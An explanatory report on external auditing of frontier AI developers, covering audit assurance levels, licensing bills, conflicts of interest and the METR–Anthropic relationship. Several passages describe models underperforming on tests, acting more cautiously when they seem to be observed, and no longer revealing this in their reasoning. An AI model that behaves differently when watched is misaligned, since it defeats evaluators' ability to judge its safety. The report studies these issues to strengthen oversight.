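**At AAL-1**, the company lets the auditor use a model through an interface and switch off the filters around it. Suppose the model scores below the threshold on the auditor's own private tests. That is good evidence about the model the auditor was given, but the main evidence that the public is using the same one is the company's signed statement. If an employee supplied the wrong version by mistake, the auditor might never know. The auditor also reads the company's account of its own tests without confirming that staff ran them as described.

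At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's tests and compares the scores with those the company reported. They read some of the testing logs, in case staff ran a test five times and reported only the most reassuring result. They also look inside the model for signs that it performed below its ability on the tests. The auditor uses release records and interviews to check whether anyone considered the scores before approving the release.

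The auditor checks that the public product uses the tested model by comparing their statistical signatures, based, for example, on the pattern of responses to fixed prompts. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't yet know the limits of such signatures. Little work has examined whether they would reveal a change to the filters or standing instructions, so an auditor might not notice that the public is using the right model with weaker safeguards. A company determined to cheat could also hide a whole training run, since the auditor sees only samples.

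**At AAL-3**, the auditor has white-box access to every model and follows major decisions as the company makes them. They can trace the tested version from training to release. If the company later alters the model, automatic monitoring raises an alarm and the certificate is no longer valid. The auditor also compares records of the company's chip activity with the training runs it declared. If engineers secretly trained the model further after the test, a large enough run should appear in the chip records but not among the declared ones. The main remaining risk is that someone has tampered with the monitoring.

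**At AAL-4**, the auditors assume that the company is trying to deceive them and has plenty of money to do so. The chips produce cryptographic evidence of what they are running, and the logs show whether anyone has altered them. Several separate teams check this evidence, make unannounced visits, and take some chips apart to look for tampering. Employees can earn a reward for reporting computing power that the company has hidden. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between countries such as the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

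Even at AAL-4, though, the auditor might confirm with near certainty that the right model got a low score on a poor test, or that it scored below a threshold the company had set too high. Even complete access to chips and logs would not show whether the test or the threshold was sound.

### The industry's narrower view

Developers see a more modest role for outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes the practices of the industry body's member firms, and treats outside assessment as a complement to internal safety work, not a replacement. Assessors may confirm a company's findings by rerunning its tests or reviewing its reasoning. They may also test the model with their own methods or try to break its safeguards. Finally, they may provide expertise the company's staff lack, for example in biological weapons, though helping a company design its tests, while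 useful, is not a check on the company.

The Forum is more concrete than most advocates of auditing about how to examine a test. It suggests that outsiders rerun a test when a model scores just below a danger threshold. Outsiders often find mistakes in the original code, or find that slightly rewording a prompt changes the score. They can also check what the test measures, since a cybersecurity test made of puzzles may show only that a model is good at puzzles. An auditor checking the claim about the released model would need to do all this too.

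The two approaches differ mainly over who decides what to examine. In the Forum's account, the developer decides when to bring in assessors and how much they may examine, and gives them only the minimum information necessary. The account doesn't cover broader auditing of companies, so the assessors it describes might never see the internal model with the wider permissions.

The Forum gives sensible reasons for caution. It says that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, that technical standards are lacking, and that internal teams know their own systems best. These are reasons to keep the internal teams, which Brundage and colleagues also want, but they don't justify letting the company choose the questions that outsiders ask about it.

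### Objections to external audit

Critics doubt that the science of AI auditing is ready. Krywko found that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit, and Huo (2026) reported similar questions about the field in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The Forum concedes that assessors design their studies so differently that their results are hard to compare.

Advocates can reply that much of an audit doesn't depend on this science. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it described and followed its own release rules, even if the tests are crude. The auditor can also report that the tests are too weak to support the company's conclusion, which the company may be reluctant to admit. This reply is good for questions about the company's conduct, but much weaker for the question most people care about, whether the model is dangerous.

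Testing is harder because a model's answers can depend on who the user appears to be. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity, and the answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work at an AI company. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, which is a worrying trend. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko.

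Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect anyone to be watching. Steinhardt objects that random samples of past use won't help anyone anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both samples of real use and tests designed to find new problems, and a company would have to give them access to its usage records. The possibility that a model behaves differently when it expects to be watched also affects the company's own tests, so it is a poor reason to prefer internal testing.

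Companies worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues explain that an auditor who can examine safety filters may learn how to get past them, and that even the probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal something about its design. An auditor who works for several developers might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

Casper and colleagues reply that other industries manage similar risks. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. AI auditors could work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, or use an interface that lets them study a model's internals without copying its weights. They could also develop tests on a mock model and submit them to be run on the real one. Employees may be a greater danger than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers.

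Some of these protections are still immature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used secure hardware to keep both the model and the test private, but it involved only small systems not in commercial use. Companies could already start with vetted people working on site, although this is slow and would be hard to expand.

Audits are also expensive and take up the company's time. Staff have to supervise the auditors and answer their questions, and a long audit could delay a release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard procedures and a dedicated contact person to save time. The shortage of qualified people will probably be harder to solve. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, and AI companies can offer such people far more money. Brundage told Kahn that auditors could form "dream teams"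 from accounting firms, cybersecurity companies, safety non-profits and universities. This might work for a few companies but would be difficult for the whole industry at once.

An audit can also do harm by reassuring people too much. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects people. The second danger is quite realistic. Brundage and colleagues expect that a developer could use a favourable audit in court to show that it had followed good practice, and they warn governments against giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for shallow audits.

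They would also require each report to state its assurance level, what the auditor left out and where the company refused access. If a company withheld records without good reason, the auditor would assume the worst, as financial auditors may. These rules should help readers who study the report. But AI auditors will probably face the same expectations gap as financial auditors, and many people may take "audited at AAL-1" to mean "safe".

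## Should AI auditors be licensed, and by whom?

Anyone in the United States can open a firm and call it an AI auditor. Signing the audit of a listed company's accounts requires an accountant's licence and a firm registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, but no equivalent authority checks the people who declare an AI model acceptably safe. Readers of an AI audit therefore have to judge the auditor as well as the report. In 2026 American lawmakers considered proposals to help them, ranging from a strict federal licence to a simple register.

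### What a credential would certify

If an outside team reports that a model gives little help with biological weapons, readers will want to know that the team was competent, which here means it included both biologists and people skilled at getting a model to do its best. The team should also be independent of the developer and secure enough to keep dangerous answers and trade secrets from leaking. Its method should be sound enough that another team with the same access would probably reach the same conclusion.

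Experts on AI are not always independent of the companies they might audit. Brundage and colleagues point out that many people who understand frontier models well own shares in the companies that build them. They would bar a lead auditor from directly owning shares in the company under audit, but let other team members who own shares take part if they disclose them.

An authority can license individual auditors, as it does accountants. A licence shows what an auditor knew on the day of the exam, but it is weak evidence of independence, which depends largely on the contracts of the auditor's employer. Accrediting a firm can include checks on its finances, conflicts of interest and office security, but a good firm can still assign a weak team to an audit.

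Unlike a credential, a published standard applies to a particular piece of work. Any evaluator can follow it and say so without asking permission. This is quick and cheap, but readers have to take the evaluator's word for it unless someone checks. A credential becomes a licence when the law forbids people to do the work without it.

### The standards that already exist

Calls to accredit AI auditors predate ChatGPT. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved algorithmic audits or was directly relevant to them. They surveyed 152 of these people anonymously and interviewed ten leaders in the field. Almost none of those surveyed thought existing regulation was sufficient. The paper recommended mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and a role for the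 people whom a system might harm. It also recommended formal evaluation of auditors, and possibly accreditation.

The survey's respondents already worked on audits and might gain from a law that required more audits. Their field was also much more concerned with discrimination than with catastrophic risk. The survey is therefore better evidence of what auditors found frustrating in 2022 than of what a licence for frontier auditors should contain.

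The most formal scheme today comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Their standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out what an organisation needs to manage AI responsibly, such as policies, assigned roles and risk assessment procedures. Certification firms check companies against it, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for those firms, including staff competence. A national accreditation body can then check the certification firm, so AI already has accredited auditors of a kind.

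Anthropic obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025. But the certificate covers how a company manages AI, and a company could hold one even if no outsider had tested whether its models could help to build a weapon. ISO/IEC 42006 is more useful as an example of how to organise accreditation than as a guide to which frontier auditors to trust.

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is closer to the work frontier evaluators do. Brundage and colleagues call it the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. The standard requires evaluators to disclose who they are, what they examined, how the company limited their access, what they may not publish, and any potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Their pay cannot depend on their findings. The standard also calls for evaluators to choose their own methods.

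The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites early adoption of the AEF-1 standard by METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The letter's 100-plus signatories want such conditions "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". AEF-1 mainly concerns the terms on which evaluators work, so an honest but careless evaluator could probably meet most of it. Since the Forum represents evaluators, the profession is also writing its own rules, as American accountants once did.

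### Tiered accreditation and an "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues want individual auditors to have a credential with a foundation tier that covers AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Auditors could then add endorsements in specialities such as biosecurity, information security or the evaluation of dangerous capabilities. An audit firm could earn accreditation through its credentialed staff and its systems for checking its own work, and governments could require an accredited firm to audit the AI they buy.

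People without the credential could still do limited tasks, such as technical analysis. Brundage and colleagues especially want university researchers to work on audits after some extra training, because academia has many people with the right skills and fewer financial ties to developers. This flexibility seems essential while qualified auditors are scarce.

They would let the field set up the accreditation programme, under a non-profit overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The government would have the final say over the overseer's standards, but the overseer could pay more than government salaries, which matters because the people it oversees can earn very large sums. The overseer would inspect audits, publish analyses of the market, withdraw credentials, and fine auditors or refer serious violations for enforcement.

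The overseer's inspectors might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access and compare the conclusions. This would be expensive, but it would test the quality that readers of an audit care about most. If competent teams often disagreed, the overseer would also learn that the methods were not yet good enough for licensing.

Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will learn to satisfy the rules without finding the dangers, and that written standards will take years to change while models change in months. They would therefore keep the goals of an audit stable and let the methods vary. To stop one government or industry from controlling the body that oversees auditors, they suggest varying its funding sources, choosing many board members from outside both AI and auditing, and letting several governments appoint and remove members. Because creating this body may take time,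 they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for public assessments of audit quality in the meantime.

### The record of the accounting oversight board

The accounting board has far more power than any body in AI. It inspects auditors of listed companies every year if they have more than 100 such clients, and at least once every three years otherwise. Inspectors examine parts of the audits they select. The markets regulator, the SEC, appoints the board's members and must approve its rules.

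After two decades of this, inspectors still find many bad audits. The board's staff reported that in 34 per cent of the audits inspected in 2021, the auditor had given an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The rate rose to 40 per cent in 2022 and 46 per cent in 2023, then fell to 39 per cent in 2024. The four largest American firms did better, at 26 per cent in 2023 and 20 per cent in 2024.

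These figures exaggerate the problem in one respect, since inspectors choose many audits they consider risky. A deficient audit also doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong. But financial auditors are licensed, follow detailed standards that are decades old, and know that an inspector may read their files. AI auditors will have much less settled methods, so they are unlikely to do better at first.

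Some critics think the board is too lenient. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported in 2019 that inspectors had found more than 800 defective audits by the four largest firms, but the board had brought only 18 enforcement cases against them. The law also requires the board to keep its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This encourages firms to do so, but investors may not learn of a weakness in time to act on it.

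Others think the board costs too much or duplicates the SEC's work. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and give its duties to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate.

Audit firms have also tried to cheat their inspectors. In 2019 the SEC fined KPMG $50 million, partly because former staff of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board had given the firm confidential lists of audits due for inspection. KPMG had used the lists to revise some of its files before the inspectors saw them. An AI overseer would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors and developers, so it would face the risk of such leaks from the start.

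### Three designs for a law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has the most detailed licensing scheme. It requires two kinds of examination, but a licence for only one.

A "large" developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor needs no licence, but must have "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.

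A "very large" developer, one with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the same period, must also retain a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough. The unlicensed auditor, roughly speaking, checks whether the company kept its promises. Requiring a licence to assess whether those promises are adequate is sensible, because that task takes far more judgement and a reader can less easily check the answer.

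An Under Secretary of Commerce would grant the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Expert panels could advise on these decisions.

A licensed verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to send a supplementary report. It would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model.

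The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence, used obsolete methods or seriously departed from its plan. A verifier would also lose its licence if it approved a model whose risks turned out to be unacceptable, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

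However, the bill defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about how those benefits and risks compare, and a reader could not tell from their licences which of them was right.

The bill also gives licensed verifiers broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditors may need some protection, since one case could ruin a small firm, but they oppose blanket immunity. The clause doesn't protect developers, so victims could still sue them. But the bill's verification section sets fines only for developers, so the main risk for a careless verifier would be losing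 its licence.

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It was still with two House committees in September. An earlier draft had already met industry resistance, partly over what one critic called its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

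California's SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, is an earlier version of the same idea. In its early form, the bill would have had the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, after reviewing each organisation's plan. The grounds for withdrawing approval were much like those in the FRONTIER Act. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries or damage, which would have given developers a reason to seek the most lenient certifier. The bill did not become law in 2025.

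Anthropic took a different approach in a draft bill that it circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. The developer could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. But Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators would certify their own fitness and the department could never set standards for them.

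| | FRONTIER Act | SB 813, early version | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves the auditor? | An Under Secretary of Commerce | California's attorney general | Nobody; evaluators register and certify themselves |
| Must developers use one? | Yes, if very large | No, but certification helps in court | Yes |
| Who sets the methods? | The applicant proposes them and the government approves them | The applicant proposes them and the state approves them | The draft lets Commerce set no standards |
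| Status | In House committees since July 2026 | Did not become law in 2025 | A discussion draft that Anthropic has promised to revise |

Anthropic's leaked draft bill is weaker than the company's published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which recommends that governments and industry set standards for evaluators. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to critics that the draft did not include everything the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes his promise to make it clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. This would be an improvement, because the leaked draft would have overridden some state laws on outside evaluation without creating a federal standard to replace them.

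Senate negotiators have been arguing about whether private auditors should do this work at all. Senator Amy Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts to test their models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026).

### Would a licence keep out bad auditors?

Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who thinks that without a licensing requirement, auditors will compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". His reasoning is convincing where a developer must buy an audit and can choose who does it. A strict auditor would lose customers to a lenient one, and outsiders could not easily tell their reports apart. Mowshowitz adds that the evaluator may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, so a lenient one could mislead the government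 as well.

A register alone would do little about this. BF Borgers, an American accounting firm, was registered with the accounting board when the SEC accused it in 2024 of a fraud that affected more than 1,500 company filings. The SEC said the firm had copied old audit papers and changed the dates. The SEC banned the firm, but by then it had been producing worthless audits for years.

Registration combined with inspection has a better record. *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Congress created the board. Those that left were of lower quality on average than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their next firm. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that foreign auditors whom the board could inspect reported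 more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and more doubts about whether clients would survive, than auditors in countries that kept its inspectors out.

The case for making the entrance exam harder is weaker. Many American states began to require 150 hours of university credit for an accountant's licence, which usually means a fifth year of study. *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2022) found that the rule reduced the number of new accountants without making them noticeably better. Exams also don't guarantee honesty. In 2022 the SEC fined EY $100 million because some of its auditors had cheated on tests needed for their licences, including ethics tests.

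This evidence comes from accounting, where inspectors have long-established rules to compare an audit with. It still suggests that an AI overseer should put more effort into checking finished audits than into setting elaborate qualifications, particularly while the field has so few people. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this by letting the Under Secretary order a fresh assessment to check a verifier's findings. But it would not require routine inspections like the accounting board's unless the Under Secretary added them by regulation.

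### What licensing could damage

The departure of 600 weak auditors also shows how licensing can concentrate a market. The collapse of Arthur Andersen reduced the number of large audit firms from five to four, and those four now audit nearly all of America's largest listed companies. Regulators find it hard to punish any of them severely because clients would have few alternatives. An AI overseer would have the same difficulty if it had only three or four licensed verifiers and could punish them only by revoking their licenses.

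The FRONTIER Act would address some of this by having Congress's auditors report every year on how many verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, and what keeps others out. It would also let a licensed verifier subcontract work to specialists, so a small biosecurity group could contribute without running a whole audit. But the duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one able to take on a client. If the standard were so strict that nobody qualified, that duty would never begin, and the largest developers would face only the annual check against their own frameworks.

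Licensing could also keep audit methods from improving. The Act tries to avoid this by letting each applicant propose its own tests and by allowing a license to be revoked if the methods become obsolete. But a verifier with an approved plan has some reason to stick to it, even when a new kind of model requires an improvised test. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals and let the methods vary. This seems better suited to a science this young, though it leaves the overseer with more disputes about whether an audit was good enough.

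Independent researchers would not need a FRONTIER licence to study public models or publish criticism. But licensing could still hurt them if developers used it as a reason to refuse access to anyone without a licence. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter argues that embedded evaluators should supplement, not replace, broader access for independent researchers. A licensing law could support both by requiring developers to give licensed verifiers deep access and protecting outsiders who test the public product in good faith.

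Whoever grants the licences would also gain power over what the public hears. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, so an administration that disliked a verifier's findings could look for a reason to revoke its licence. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft to protect itself from a "capricious" executive branch that had already targeted it. The fear is reasonable, but the draft deals with it by removing both the official who might abuse the standards and the standards themselves.

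An independent board would be safer, although in 2010 the Supreme Court limited how independent such a board can be, when it ruled that Congress had made the accounting board's members too hard to remove. State licences would also offer protection. An auditor might need approval in both California and New York, which would be inconvenient, but neither state alone could put it out of business.

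## Can an auditor be independent of the company that pays or hosts it?

Licensing rules can stop an auditor from owning shares in the company it examines, but the company usually still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to keep a client therefore has a reason not to upset it. Some AI evaluators refuse payment from the companies they evaluate, but they still rely on access that those companies can withdraw.

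### What a strict report can cost

Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and could keep the contract for four more years. The auditor discovers that the developer botched an important safety test. If the auditor reports this plainly, there is a 50 per cent chance that the developer will hire someone else next year. If the auditor plays it down, that chance falls to 5 per cent, but there is also a 5 per cent chance that someone will later expose the lenient report, costing the auditor $10 million in fines and lost business. These figures are illustrative.

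| | Strict report | Lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| This year's fee | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Expected later fees | 50% of $4 million = $2.0 million | 95% of $4 million = $3.8 million |
| Expected cost of exposure | None | 5% of $10 million = $0.5 million |
| Expected total | $3.0 million | $4.3 million |

The lenient report is worth $1.3 million more to the auditor. Leniency is more profitable whenever the extra risk of losing the client, multiplied by the later fees, is greater than the chance of exposure multiplied by its cost. Here the first amount is $1.8 million (45 per cent of $4 million) and the second is $0.5 million.

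The auditor would expect to earn more from the strict report if the chance of exposure rose above 18 per cent, or if exposure cost more than $36 million. Bigger fines deter only up to a point, because a small firm cannot lose more than it has. If the developer could not replace the auditor, either report would earn the auditor $5 million in fees, and only the lenient one would risk a penalty.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

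In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for this conflict in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required many heavily polluting plants to hire private auditors. The auditors visited each plant three times a year to measure pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

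The rules were strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, the regulator could disqualify any team that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some of the measurements.

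The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to move 233 of them, chosen at random, to a new system for two years, while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
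- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The colleges also re-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. In that group, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, probably because a very low reading attracts more suspicion. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, a fall of 23 percentage points.

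About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more truthfully when the plant neither chose nor paid them, so the result can't be explained by better auditors.

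Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on each other. A well-paid auditor might still take a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings. Re-checks are weak if plants can choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts customers. And an auditor assigned at random will still skimp on the work if the fee doesn't cover it.

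AI auditors face much the same conflict of interest, and the experiment is strong evidence that changing auditors' incentives can change what they report. In the example above, a 20 per cent chance of exposure would reduce the value of the lenient report to $2.8 million, slightly less than the value of the strict one.

The remedy would be harder to copy for AI audits. An inspector can check a pollution audit by measuring the same chimney again with the same instrument and comparing both readings with a legal limit. Someone re-checking an AI audit would need the same access to the same version of the model, and two competent teams might still disagree about what the results mean. Gujarat also had dozens of certified audit firms and a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity, whereas few organisations could audit a frontier developer. The experiment doesn't show whether an industry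 would accept a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves.

### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay, and the companies that issue the debt usually pay for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of whether this biases ratings. In one, from 2011, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that the same companies received from an agency that charged issuers and an agency that charged investors. The ratings differed more when the agency that charged issuers plausibly had more business at stake. Any difference in the agencies' methods wouldn't easily explain that pattern.

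Griffin and Tang, also in 2011, studied how a single agency rated collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans and other debts that banks sell to investors in slices. The agency's internal surveillance team judged these products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business side. Differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency apparently had the skill to get the ratings right, so hiring more experts might not have helped much.

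After the 2008 financial crisis began, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An issuer that disliked its rating would still have to pay for it but could go to another agency next time. Many AI rules have the same gap. The AEF-1 standard and Anthropic's draft bill both forbid payment that depends on an evaluator's findings. In the worked example, the developer pays this year's fee whatever the report says, but the evaluator still earns more by writing a lenient report.

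### How AI evaluators support themselves

Apollo Research generally charges its clients a market rate. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on results and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These are good rules, but an evaluator that follows them all still depends on keeping its clients.

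METR relies on donations instead, and lists supporters such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, which are valuable because developers measure and sell the use of their models in tokens.

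Companies don't pay METR a fee, but they could cut off its access to their models and private evidence, which it needs for much of its work. A group that exists to warn the public about AI might fear losing that access more than a firm fears losing a contract. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator that uses the company's laptops, offices and models can't be fully independent of it operationally.

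### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company socially, too small, and removable at will. On the social ties, Gyges starts from METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also said it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties, such as having dated or lived with the people under audit, would have to step aside.

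Gyges also sees indirect financial ties. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, once supported the organisation that METR split off from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier companies doesn't appear to cover people who only invest in those companies.

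The objection that METR is too small is partly right. METR says it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic has thousands. METR could not watch everything that happens at Anthropic, but it could still answer a narrow question well, such as whether a particular section of a risk report is sound. Its size therefore limits how much it can cover more than how reliable its findings are.

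METR's record is the best evidence that friendship hasn't made it lenient. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's argument and use of a staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR much deeper access five months later. In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

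These reviews show that METR will criticise Anthropic in public and that Anthropic will tolerate it, but not what would happen if METR found something that could stop a profitable release. As far as the public knows, Anthropic has never had to choose between METR's approval and a large amount of money.

Part of Gyges's complaint is about Anthropic rather than METR. Anthropic's chief executive compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, while METR has said in the past that it doesn't claim to audit companies or hold them to account. Gyges also suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest and publish the result. This would cost little and would probably resolve more of the dispute than another exchange of essays.

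### Jobs, rivals and shared donors

Evaluators can also be tempted by the prospect of a job at the company they are evaluating. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, notes that one of the evaluators for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. The AEF-1 checklist covers only whether evaluation staff work for the developer or its direct competitors during the evaluation, so METR could truthfully answer "No". METR disclosed the talks anyway, but a less scrupulous evaluator could have followed the checklist without disclosing them.

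The AEF-1 checklist doesn't ask about past jobs either. A researcher who left OpenAI for METR later contributed to a METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist didn't mention his old job. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the journal *PNAS*, which asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months.

An evaluator controlled by a rival of the company it evaluates would likely write an unfairly harsh report, a danger that most discussions of independence ignore. OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded evaluator in November 2026, although Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but doesn't expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator.

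In an earlier essay on the field as a whole, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks whether anyone would trust the same arrangement in oil or tobacco. He also quotes METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a "reasonable person" outside METR would trust an assessment materially less if they knew all the details. By that standard, an evaluator might have to worry about ties that have never influenced its work.

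### The political attacks

These ties became a political issue in September 2026. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. Critics also singled out people at METR for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members prioritize preventing an AI catastrophe.

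One example was METR's investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that METR takes no funding from frontier developers. An Anthropic employee had also recently moved to METR.

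AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to evaluating its models. This reasonably explains the ties, but it doesn't make them harmless.

The two accusations also imply opposite mistakes. Friendship with a company's staff should make an evaluator too lenient, while a strong belief in catastrophic risk could make one too alarmed. The same evaluator might be too lenient on some questions and too alarmed on others. Readers can look for either mistake by checking the conclusion against the evidence, but only if the company lets the evaluator publish that evidence. In the October assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

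### The Forum's conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum set out its own conditions for independence in its letter of September 2026. Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce, itself an evaluator, founded the Forum and chairs it. The letter calls for five things:

- **Independence:** Evaluators should keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or reward them for particular findings.
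- **Several viewpoints:** Developers should embed more than one organisation and let them explain where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- **Transparency:** Evaluators should be able to publish their methods and findings, with limited redactions, and speak to the company's board without a filter.
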